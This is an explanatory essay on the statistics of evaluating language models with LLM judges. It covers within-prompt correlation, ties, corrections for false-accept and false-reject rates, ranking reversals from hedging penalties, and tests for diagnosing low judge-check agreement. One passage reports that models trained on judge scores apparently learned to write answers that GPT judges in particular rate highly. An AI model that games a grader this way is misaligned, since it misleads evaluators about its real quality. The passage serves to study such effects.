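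The reference scores approximate quality rather than measure correctness, so Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics prompts, each with 32 responses labelled right or wrong. The overall correlation was 0.38, the correlation within prompts was 0.30, and the judge captured 30% of the gain. The two correlations are closer here because only 30% of the variation in correctness lay between prompts. With these labels, the judge's choice matters only for prompts that have both right and wrong responses, but every prompt affects the overall correlation.

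Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts, and four of them captured more of the gain than GPT-5 had:

| Judge | Overall $r$ | $r$ within prompts | Gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

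For all five judges, the correlation within prompts is lower than the overall correlation. In this group, judges with a low overall correlation also made poor choices, so a low value is a reasonable warning sign when judges score the same candidates. It is much less informative when the candidates differ. The dataset had a deliberately bad fifth response to each prompt. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, but GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four responses apart.

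### Ties and direct comparisons

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available marks and gave both responses the same mark in about two-thirds of the pairs. When several responses share the top mark, the system has to pick one of them at random. In Landesberg's example, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same mark, a random pick has an average quality of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best response.

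If there are no ties, and quality and noise are normally distributed, a judge captures a share of the gain equal to its correlation within prompts. A response whose mark is one standard deviation above the prompt average is then expected to have quality $r_{\text{within}}$ standard deviations above average, so picking the highest mark yields that fraction of the best possible gain. GPT-5 would then capture 27% of the gain instead of 21%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and other departures from the ideal case.

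A judge may also give tied marks to responses that it can tell apart. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of responses by showing GPT-5 both responses at once and asking which was better. The share of tied pairs fell from 59.8% with separate marks to 3.9%, and the captured gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate marks were tied but the reference scores differed. GPT-5 now chose a winner in nearly all of these, and it was right 78.5% of the time. The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad response, which inflates the captured gain, but Landesberg used the same pairs for both methods.

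However, direct comparison did worse when the judge chose the best of four responses by comparing every pair. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini captured 26.2% of the gain with separate marks and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is far from its 21.0% in the main study, so the pilot is a poor guide to the size of any effect. Still, the advantage on pairs doesn't automatically carry over to larger sets, so a team that wants to select from four answers should test the judge on sets of four.

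Averaging several marks for each response can also break ties. With one GPT-5 mark per response, the top mark was tied on 99% of 500 prompts. Landesberg reduced this to 29% by averaging five marks per response. The share of correct choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so ties did not cause most of the mistakes.

Rescaling the marks without changing their order does not help, because the highest mark stays the highest. Landesberg rescaled five judges' marks this way to fit the reference scores more closely. The overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but the captured gain hardly changed.

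### Ranking systems

A ranking compares averages over many answers, so a judge that is often wrong about single answers can still put systems in the right order. Suppose a judge passes a share $a$ of wrong answers (its false-accept rate) and fails a share $b$ of right ones (its false-reject rate). If a system answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, the judge's pass rate for it is

$$q = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

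With $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.1, the judge passes 69% of the answers from a system that is 70% accurate and 76% of those from one that is 80% accurate. The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. With 1,000 answers from each system, the standard error of the difference is 2 points, so chance is very unlikely to reverse the order. With 100 answers each, the standard error is 6.3 points, and the worse system would score higher about 13% of the time.

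A much weaker judge can also separate the two systems if it scores more answers. If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.2, the judge's correlation with the check is only 0.20, and the pass rates are 74% and 76%. This 2-point gap is a fifth of the true one, but 10,000 answers from each system would reduce its standard error to 0.6 points, which is small enough to detect it.

This works only if the judge has the same error rates for both systems. Suppose the better system hedges, and the first judge, like some others, marks down hedged answers. The judge's false-reject rate for that system rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The system's pass rate becomes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 64%, so the worse system now leads by 5 points.

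| Judge | $r$ over both systems' answers | Pass rate, 70% accurate system | Pass rate, 80% accurate system |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ = 0.2, $b$ = 0.1 | 0.68 | 69% | 76% |
| $a$ = 0.6, $b$ = 0.2 | 0.20 | 74% | 76% |
| $a$ = 0.2, $b$ = 0.1, or 0.25 for the better system | 0.57 | 69% | 64% |

The judge with a correlation of 0.57 ranks the two systems in the wrong order, while the judge with a correlation of 0.20 ranks them correctly. Scoring more answers with the first judge would only make the wrong order look more certain. The order reverses if the judge rejects more than about 19% of the better system's correct answers, so a moderate penalty for hedging is enough to cause this.

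*Judging the Judges* (2025) compared language models' verdicts on whether documents were relevant to a search query with people's verdicts. One group's judges had low agreement with people (a kappa of about 0.18), yet they ranked the search systems almost as people's verdicts did, with rank correlations above 0.9. But *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that a high rank correlation is easier to reach when the systems are varied. A judge can place strong systems above weak ones and still be unable to separate the best two, which is often the comparison people care about.

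*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested five judges against human votes on 4,000 comparisons between nine systems. The judges' median kappa was 0.217. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges each ranked about 2 in the opposite order from the human votes, two each reversed about 6, and the fifth reversed about 15, which is not much better than the 18 expected from random rankings. Random errors could produce a result like each of these. With so few systems, the ranking alone can't show whether a judge is biased against one of them.

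A judge that is uniformly stricter across systems doesn't change the ranking. In *BenGER*, replacing the judge changed the average scores of 12 systems but not their order. This suggests that differences in strictness didn't affect the ranking, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all the judges share.

### Estimating how accurate a system is

A judge's pass rate is usually a biased estimate of accuracy, but anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can correct it. Solving the equation for $q$ gives

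$$p = \frac{q - a}{1 - a - b}$$

If a judge with $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.1 passes 86.5% of a system's answers, the system's accuracy is (0.865 − 0.2)/0.7 = 95%. The pass rate is 8.5 points too low because nearly all the answers are right and the judge fails a tenth of the right ones. For a system that is only 30% accurate, the same judge passes 41%, which is 11 points too high. The two kinds of error cancel only at an accuracy of $a/(a+b)$, here 67%, so a pass rate close to the true accuracy may be luck. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that intervals around uncorrected estimates contained the true value almost always in some cases and never in others, depending on the judge and the model it was scoring.

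The correction does not use $r$. At an accuracy of 95%, this judge's correlation with a perfect check is only 0.45, partly because so few answers are wrong. The corrected estimate is still exact if the error rates are known exactly.

In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, give a margin of error that takes this into account. If the judge scores $n$ unlabelled answers, and people have labelled $m_w$ wrong answers and $m_r$ right ones to measure its errors, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is about

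$$\frac{1}{1-a-b}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_w} + p^2\,\frac{b(1-b)}{m_r}}$$

The first term under the root comes from the limited number of answers the judge scored. The other two come from uncertainty about $a$ and $b$. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also adjust each rate slightly, as if the judge had made a few extra right and wrong decisions.

Dividing by $1-a-b$ magnifies every source of uncertainty. When $a+b$ equals 1, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about accuracy. Near that point, a small error in $q$ causes a large error in $p$. For a system that is 95% accurate, with 1,000 unlabelled answers, 100 labelled right answers and 100 labelled wrong ones, the 95% margin of error is ±8.6 points when $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.1. When $a$ = 0.7 and $b$ = 0.2, the divisor falls from 0.7 to 0.1 and the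 margin grows to ±79 points, which is too wide for the estimate to be useful.

Most of the ±8.6-point margin comes from uncertainty about the false-reject rate, which has the largest effect when most answers are right. Lee and colleagues therefore propose labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels between right and wrong answers to make the interval as short as possible. Under their rule, about 164 of the 200 labels in this example would go to right answers, which would cut the margin to ±7.0 points.

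But if people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers from the system and ignored the judge, the margin would be only ±3.0 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than this, assuming it can score unlimited answers and both methods use the same number of human labels. Under their condition, a judge with $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.1 never does better, whatever the system's accuracy. They also tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on human votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to do better than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

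### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the new ones. The share of right answers can differ between the two sets, because $a$ and $b$ describe wrong and right answers separately. Some other methods don't allow for this difference. Prediction-powered inference, for example, adds the average gap between human and judge verdicts on the labelled answers to the judge's pass rate on the new ones. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, it became biased when the share of right answers differed between the two sets, while their own estimate did not.

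A difference in style is harder to correct for. If one system hedges more than another, the judge's false-reject rates for the two may differ, and applying the same correction to both cannot repair a reversed ranking. In the example with pass rates of 69% and 64%, the judge's false-reject rate over both systems' right answers is 0.18. Using that rate for both gives corrected accuracies of 79% for the worse system and 71% for the better one. Using each system's own rate gives their true accuracies, 70% and 80%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that comparing models is more fragile than estimating the accuracy of one, because a correction may not fit all of them equally well.

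Researchers can measure the error rates separately for each system. Or they can correct the pass rate within each group of similar answers and then average the results, as Lee and colleagues suggest for features such as response length. Both approaches need more labels.

Correcting the judge's figures separately for each model can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by how often people preferred their answers in Chatbot Arena, and repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data. They used a tenth of the human votes in each split to correct the judge's figures, and for GPT-4.1 they also tried 40%. The table shows how often the judge's figures gave exactly the same order as the human votes.

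| Judge | Share of votes used for the correction | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's uncorrected ranking was already mostly right, so correcting it with few labels mainly added noise. In the same benchmark, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals contained the true preference rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate models of similar quality.

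### Judges that rarely reject

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, corrected judges that accepted far too many invalid comments. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 then judged whether each comment was valid. People labelled all the comments from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

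Because valid comments were common, such a judge can look accurate. If 93% of comments are valid and a judge accepts 96% of those and 75% of the rest, its verdicts are right 91% of the time and its pass rate is 94.5%, only 1.5 points too high. Yet its correlation with the human labels is just 0.24. If only 80% of the comments were valid, the pass rate would still be 91.8%, so it would barely reflect a large drop in quality.

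Some judges were too strict instead. The largest error by any single judge was an underestimate of 17.6 points, for comments by Qwen Coder Plus. People considered 92.8% of these comments valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

Jain and colleagues first tried combining the 14 verdicts. A majority vote had a maximum error of 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 after they repaired many of the missing or badly formatted verdicts. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected reduced the maximum error to 2.8 points. But no vote can catch a mistake that every judge misses, and all 14 missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments.

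Their other method uses the same equation as the correction for a single judge. For each pair of judge and comment-writing model, the equation predicts the judge's pass rate from the model's share of valid comments and the judge's two error rates. Jain and colleagues chose the values that best fitted both the 196 pass rates and the available human labels. Without any human labels, the maximum error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's comments, the method matched the best vote, and with labels for five models, it estimated the sixth to within 1.2 points.

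The method assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model's comments. It also needs a lot of human work, since labelling five of the six models' comments took about 200 hours. Even then, its estimates can be close and still put the models in the wrong order. An error of 1.2 points is larger than the differences among four of the six models, which had between 92.8% and 93.5% valid comments according to the human labels.

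## How to find the cause of a low correlation

The correlation of 0.44 for the hundred invented answers could fit any of the four explanations. Researchers can tell them apart with five tests, each of which changes one thing or adds one source of evidence. The table shows the result each explanation predicts.

| Test | The judge errs | The check errs | The two measure different properties | The cause is statistical |
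|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read disagreements blind | Readers agree with the check | Readers agree with the judge | Readers can defend both scores | Readers find few real mistakes |
| Rescore under another stated rule | $r$ stays low under every sensible rule | $r$ rises when the rule stops failing good answers | $r$ rises when the rule matches the judge's instructions | $r$ changes only as much as its ceiling |
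| Edit only the hedge | The mark changes, against the instructions | The mark stays the same but the check's verdict changes | The mark changes, as the instructions require | Neither changes beyond random variation |
| Add a second judge or a person | The newcomer agrees with the check | The newcomer agrees with the judge | The newcomer agrees with whichever scorer uses the same rule | The newcomer's $r$ with the check is about as low, but few verdicts conflict |
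| Reword the judge's instructions | $r$ varies between wordings with the same meaning | $r$ stays low | $r$ rises when the judge has to mark correctness alone | $r$ stays low unless the marks spread out differently |

The statistical explanation is the easiest to check because it needs no new data. It accounts for only part of the shortfall here, since the highest possible correlation for these answers is 0.72. Different causes can also affect different groups of answers at once, so it helps to know which groups matter before running the other tests.

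### Which answers lower the correlation

Recalculating $r$ after changing one group of answers shows how much that group matters.

| Change | $r$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| Leave out the right but hedged answers | 0.93 |
| The check counts the hedged answers as wrong | 0.95 |
| The judge gives the hedged answers a 5 instead of a 3 | 0.94 |
| Leave out the fluent wrong answers | 0.50 |
| The judge gives the fluent wrong answers a 1 instead of a 4 | 0.75 |
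| Leave out the partly right answers | 0.19 |
| The check gives the partly right answers half a point | 0.33 |

The hedged answers affect the correlation most. Leaving out the partly right answers lowers it, because the judge and the check both rate those answers below average, and they agree on few other groups.

The effect of a change also depends on which other changes come first. Correcting the marks of the fluent wrong answers raises $r$ from 0.44 to 0.75 if nothing else changes. But if the judge already gives the hedged answers a 5, the same correction leaves $r$ unchanged at 0.94. All the right answers then have a 5. Before the correction, half of the wrong answers are one point below that and half are two points below. Afterwards, half are two points below and half are four. The gaps have doubled, which doesn't change $r$. With a pass mark of 4, however, the correction cuts the judge's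 false-accept rate from 50% to zero, so a researcher who corrected the hedged answers' marks first and then looked only at $r$ would wrongly conclude that the judge's worst mistakes didn't matter.

### Why the rule with the highest correlation can be wrong

The recalculations show which answers lower the correlation, but not which scorer is wrong about them. The correlation rises to 0.94 if the judge stops penalising hedged answers and to 0.95 if the check starts failing them. These changes contradict each other, and the 0.01 difference is no reason to prefer the second.

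A check that fails the hedged answers passes exactly the 60 answers the judge gave a 5. No other way of passing and failing these hundred answers would correlate more strongly with the judge's scores. A researcher who chose the rule with the highest $r$ would therefore be copying the judge, including any mistakes. The model's measured accuracy would also fall from 80% to 60%, although its answers had not changed.

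A better scoring rule can also lower the correlation. Giving partly right answers half a point reduces $r$ to 0.33, but may be fairer if people can use the part that is right. The choice depends on what the score is for. Researchers should write the rule down before calculating anything, and also report $r$ under the main alternatives.

### Reading the disagreements

Readers should see the question, the answer and the written rule, but not which scorer gave which verdict. Otherwise they may defer to the check because it is a fixed rule, or to the judge because it gives reasons. They can then sort the cases by the cause of the disagreement: the judge misread the content, the check or its answer key is wrong, both scorers followed their own rules but the rules differ, or the written rule doesn't settle the case.

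In the invented example, blind readers would probably find that the judge was plainly mistaken about the ten fluent wrong answers. For the 20 hedged answers, they would find the content right and then have to check the judge's instructions. A 3 is a mistake if the judge was instructed to score only correctness, but it may be reasonable if the judge was instructed to score how far a user could rely on the answer. The correlation of 0.44 could therefore have two causes, which need different fixes.

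It is safer to sample answers from every combination of mark and verdict than to sample only disagreements, because the pass mark determines which answers count as disagreements. With a pass mark of 4, the judge and the check disagree on the hedged answers and the fluent wrong ones, so a sample of disagreements would leave out the partly right answers. With a pass mark of 5, the sample would contain only hedged answers.

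Readers also make mistakes, as Mohammadi found when he reviewed his own labels. A second reader for at least part of the sample would show how often this happens.

### Changing only the hedge

Blind reading can show that the hedged answers got low marks, but not that the hedge was the reason, because those answers might also be shorter or vaguer than the others. To test the hedge, researchers can delete "I think" from the 20 hedged answers, change nothing else, and have the same judge mark them again. If the average rises from 3 to about 5, the hedge caused the low marks. If it stays near 3, the cause is something else in those answers.

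The opposite edit, adding a hedge to some plain answers, both right and wrong, is also worth making. If the judge then gives the right answers lower marks and the wrong ones higher marks, it is treating stated confidence as part of the answer. If it lowers both, it is penalising hedging itself. People should read all the edited answers first, because the hedging penalty in Datta and Baitalik's pilot disappeared once they repaired badly worded items.

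The judge should also mark some unedited answers twice, because marks can change without any edit. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, repeated part of their scoring three times with five judge models. On news summaries, run-to-run disagreement was near zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 but reached 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna. With a judge as variable as GPT-6 Luna, a few changed marks after an edit would be weak evidence that the edit caused them.

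### Adding a second judge

A second judge can show whether a result depends on how the first judge grades. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had a version with a red herring, a passage irrelevant to the answer. Measured accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower with the red herring. A judge model, Grok 4.3, graded most of the responses, so the drop could have come partly from the way it graded.

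Akimitsu therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade 2,750 of the responses. Both judges returned a usable verdict on 2,634 of them:

| | Gemini: correct | Gemini: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grok: correct | 1,485 | 6 |
| Grok: incorrect | 56 | 1,087 |

Grok and Gemini agreed on 97.6% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.95. Grok was slightly stricter, since Gemini passed the answer in 56 of the 62 disagreements. This hardly changed the result: in this sample, the red herring lowered accuracy by 15.0 points by Grok's grades and 15.2 by Gemini's.

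This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one judge. It is weaker evidence that both judges were right, because their prompts contained the same stored answer and worked solution, and an error in either could have misled both judges.

The study also has 7,434 responses that a fixed rule graded without a judge. The red herring lowered accuracy by 21.0 points on these, compared with 10.3 on the responses a judge graded. Random grading errors shrink the difference between two groups, so a poor judge could explain the smaller drop. But to halve the drop, the judge's false-accept and false-reject rates would have to total about 50%, and two judges making that many independent errors would agree far less than 97.6% of the time. The drops more likely differ because the rule graded a different kind of answer, since Akimitsu used it only for short answers it could match safely.

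A second judge is more informative if it comes from a different family of models. *Judging the Judges*, an October 2026 paper that shares its title with the earlier study of search results, trained copies of a small model on medical questions and used judges' scores as the reward. GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained copies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. When GLM-5.3-Flash, from another developer, regraded the same responses, the scores changed unevenly:

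| Judge used in training | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 33.5% | 28.5% |

The three copies had looked equally good, but the two trained with GPT judges lost the most, probably because they had learned to write answers that GPT judges in particular rate highly. The paper's main result still held, because the copy trained with its new method, which combines two judges, came first under both graders.

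### Rewording the judge's instructions

If a judge gives hedged answers lower scores because its instructions don't mention hedging, adding the sentence "Ignore expressions of doubt and mark only the content" may be enough to fix the problem. The hedged answers in the invented example should then score about 5 instead of 3. If they still score 3, the judge is not following its instructions.

Rewording a rubric so that judges agree more doesn't necessarily make their scores more accurate. Han and Kim had five judges score texts against a rubric. An editing model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human scores. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from the rest of the rubric.

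On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) by 0.069, with a 95% interval from 0.046 to 0.092. The control edits produced almost none of this gain, so the gain depended on which clauses the editor rewrote. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (the difference in rank correlation was −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chat replies, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

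The new summary rubric would have looked like an improvement to anyone who measured only agreement among the judges. A rewording could likewise raise $r$ between a judge and a check without being an improvement, so it also needs testing against independent verdicts. The control, rewriting an unrelated clause, is also worth copying. If it raises $r$ just as much, the disputed clause was not the cause.

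Judges can also differ in strictness when a rubric is clearly worded. *Judging the Judges* examines responses that GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored very differently using the same rubric. One question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the response argued that they could. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Another response chose the right hormone but left out a term that the rubric required, and its ratings were 4.00 and 2.63.

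In four training runs with 25,600 responses, the judges' ratings differed by more than a set threshold on 25.35% of the responses, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of those cases. A constant difference in strictness would not lower $r$, but this one varied from three points in the first example to 1.4 in the second.

The paper attributes both disagreements to strictness, reasoning that the rubric items were explicit. This explanation is convincing for the bone-marrow question, where GPT-4o-mini overlooked a direct contradiction, but less so for the missing term. The judges had to give one overall rating using an unweighted rubric, so they had no guidance on how many points to deduct for the omission. A partial-credit rule might have removed much of that disagreement.

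Another useful rewording asks the judge for several separate marks, which is a simpler test than a full multitrait-multimethod matrix. Akimitsu had the judge mark whether the final answer was correct and, separately, whether it was coherent, meaning that it followed from the reasoning shown. When a problem contained a red herring and the model had to explain its answer, 84.6% of the responses were coherent but only 49.1% were correct. With this gap, even a perfect judge of coherence could not have a correlation above 0.42 with correctness. A judge whose single mark mostly reflected coherence would therefore correlate poorly with a correctness check, and separate marks would help identify the cause.

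### What to publish beside the coefficient

Readers can run some of these tests themselves if researchers publish enough detail. Rao and Callison-Burch propose a checklist of eleven items, and Zhu proposes four lines to report for any judge. Both lists include error rates or counts that show whether a judge is lenient or strict. The table applies the most relevant items to the invented example and adds rules for hedges and partial credit.

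| Published beside $r$ = 0.44 | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|
| Both scales | The judge used three marks and the check two values, so $r$ could not exceed 0.72 with these marks and this base rate |
| Rule for hedges | The check passes hedged answers; failing them would give 0.95 |
| Rule for abstentions, and their number | There are none; treating hedges as abstentions and excluding them would give 0.93, but on only 80 of the 100 answers |
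| Rule for partial credit | The check gives none; half a point would give 0.33 and full credit 0.11 |
| Error rates in both directions, with the pass mark | With a pass mark of 4, the judge passes 50% of the wrong answers and fails 25% of the right ones |

The most informative item is the full table of verdicts, which takes only three rows here:

| Judge's mark | Check: pass | Check: fail |
|---|---|---|
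| 5 | 60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |

Every answer the judge scored 4 is wrong, while two-thirds of those it scored 3 are right. No single coefficient would show that the judge's scores are out of order in the middle of the scale.

The report should also include the number of answers left out because the judge abstained or returned something unusable. Han and Kim lost 27 of 129,770 judge outputs this way, too few to matter, but Zhu's judge gave no usable set of verdicts for a seventh of the answers.

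For a rubric with several criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch also ask researchers to say whether they pooled all the verdicts, averaged the results over criteria, or first reduced each answer to a single verdict. The choice matters because Zhu's judge was wrong more often about whether a whole answer passed than about individual claims. Error rates for each criterion also help to find the fault. Five of the 130 checklist lines in Zhu's study accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so it would be sensible to rewrite those lines first. If researchers report a reliability coefficient, Zhu recommends that they also report the value it would have if the verdicts were error-free.

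Finally, the margin of error should reflect how the answers are grouped. If the hundred answers came from a hundred unrelated questions, Fisher's rough method would give a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.59. If instead five models had each answered the same 20 questions, and all five answers to any one question were of the same type, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the interval would widen to between 0.00 and 0.74.

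Real data usually fall between these extremes. Zhu's judge had a false-accept rate of 10.4%. Treating every verdict as independent would give an interval of roughly 8% to 13%, but resampling whole questions gives 5.5% to 15.5%. Han and Kim resampled whole articles because their 320 test summaries came from only 20 articles. They compared the old and new rubrics on the same resampled articles, so differences in article difficulty affected both equally.
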